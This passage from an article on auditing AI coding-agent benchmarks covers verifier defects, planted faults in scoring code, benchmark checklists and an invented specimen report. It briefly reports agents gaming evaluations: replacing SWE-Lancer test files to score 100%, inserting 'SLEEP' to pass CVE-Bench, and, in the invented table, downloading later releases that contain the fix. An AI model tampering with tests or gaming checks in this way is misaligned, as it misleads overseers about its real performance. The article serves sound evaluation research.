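Reviewing only failures can raise the estimate but never lower it, because it finds correct work that the verifier rejected but not wrong work that it accepted. Evaluators are tempted to do this because failures attract attention. The software-revival study found 28 defects in its verifier; 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. False fails may have been more common, or just easier to notice. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

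A random sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of passes are wrong, a random sample of 50 passes has a 60% chance of including none of the wrong ones. Reviewers can also overlook errors in the sample, so two people should review at least some of the attempts independently.

### Testing the scoring code

Good tests can still produce wrong verdicts if the test harness, the program that runs them, is faulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore separates two questions: whether the verifier ran properly on the right piece of work, and whether it can tell good work from bad. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), only 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests that a verifying agent wrote were themselves wrong. The researchers' test harness caused more errors, because it reported a failure for every test designed to run on several inputs. They noticed only when the agent that wrote the software disputed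 the results.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured how well eight checks find faults in scoring code. Five concern the state of the environment. For example, scoring an attempt must not change the database, and scoring it twice must give the same verdict. The other three use attempts whose correct verdict is already known. An attempt that accomplishes nothing must fail, while the reference and an accepted alternative spelling must both pass.

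Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the scoring code for τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and for an artificial set of tasks. One kind made every attempt pass, another ignored the database, and a third made the verdict depend on the order of scoring. The checks detected every kind in all three settings and raised no false alarms on correct code.

The checks did slightly worse on individual defects. Each class had several variants, 21 in all, and testing them in three settings gave 63 combinations. A separate test confirmed that the defect changed how the scoring code behaved in 57 of these, and the checks caught 54 of the 57. Counting the six unconfirmed combinations, they caught 56 of 63. The three confirmed misses were all the same variant, missed once in each setting. This variant hid an error that occurred during scoring, so the check designed for such errors reported that it didn't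 apply.

The method also found a real fault. τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution to get the expected result, but it never restores the database to the state the agent left. The function's own verdict is correct, so the benchmark's standard program isn't affected. But Chen's harness scored each attempt again afterwards, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

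Chen corrected the results of 4,320 attempts by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third of the four agents, although the new top two were too close to rank. An empty submission also passed, so testing one would have exposed the fault immediately.

Chen wrote all the planted defects, so the detection rate may not apply to unknown ones. Two of the three settings also shared scoring code. The method couldn't be used on a second benchmark because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state there.

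### What checklists find

Zhu and colleagues collected many of these precautions in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The first part is for checking that an agent can succeed on a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the second is for checking that the verdict matches real success. The third part covers reporting, such as publishing the code, the statistical uncertainty and the known flaws.

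They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven had problems with their verdicts, and none met every reporting standard. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without doing any work. On OSWorld, changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

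Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One attack makes a database pause, and the verifier looked for the word `SLEEP` in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. This flaw raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points.

Some newer benchmarks report how well they meet the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. Such reports are useful, but the number of items a benchmark satisfies is a poor guide to its accuracy. Each item counts for one point, even though a single failure can be serious enough to make any score possible, as SWE-Lancer's failure to protect its tests did. SWE-bench Verified had people check its tests, as recommended, but later audits found many unfair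 ones.

### Private tests and audit trails

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for models to train on them, but it also stops outsiders from running any of these checks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's internal benchmark Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or vetted the tasks.

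Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and private benchmarks. Each score should come with the results of any audit, the unstated requirements that the tests enforce, the precautions against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer should publish a separate score for it. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without saying which tasks it had judged broken. If OpenAI identified those tasks, other researchers could check its judgments and rescore old results.

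Publishing a full audit trail could damage a benchmark that is still in use. For example, a list of function names that the tests require but the task descriptions omit would help the next model pass those tests. The owner could immediately publish the number of tasks with such requirements, then release the details once it retires those tasks. For private tasks, outside auditors could run the checks under a confidentiality agreement, provided the owner can't block publication of an unfavourable result.

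### A specimen report

Heron, the agent in this table, is invented, and so are all its results. The last column lists what a reader can rule out from each entry, assuming the report is honest.

| Entry | Invented result | What a reader can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 unpublished tasks from 80 open-source projects, with fixes made after the model's training ended | The model memorised the fixes |
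| Runs | 5 per task, with scores from 60.8% to 63.5% | The score is the best of several runs |
| Score and interval | Pass@1 of 62.0%, with a 95% interval of 56.5% to 67.5% that allows for tasks from the same project | The tests would probably accept 70% of its work on similar tasks |
| Harness | The developer's own, version 3.1, at high effort, with 200 turns, 2 hours and 16 GB of memory | An undisclosed harness or looser limits produced the score |
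| Attempt rule | One submission, no hidden verdicts, and reruns only after server faults | Retries or feedback from the tests raised the score |
| Choice of agent | Developers fixed the agent before the first run | They picked this version because it did well on these tasks |
| Access | No project history, and no internet except a software registry | The agent copied fixes from the project's history or the open web |
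| Cheating | 24 attempts downloaded a later release containing the fix and count as failures; the score would be 63.2% if they counted as successes | Detected cheating makes a large difference |
| False passes | Reviewers found 18 of 150 random passes wrong (12%, interval 8% to 18%) | Nearly all accepted work is correct |
| False fails | Reviewers found 8 of 100 random failures correct (8%, interval 4% to 15%) | Unfair tests caused most of the failures |
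| Audited subset | 59.2% on the 250 tasks that passed every check | The score comes mainly from faulty tasks |

The review results give an estimated true success rate of

0.62 × 0.88 + 0.38 × 0.08 = 57.6%

The 95% interval is about 52% to 63%, which accounts for uncertainty in both the score and the reviews. At an hour each, the 250 reviews would take one person about six weeks, and a rival agent's results would need separate reviews.
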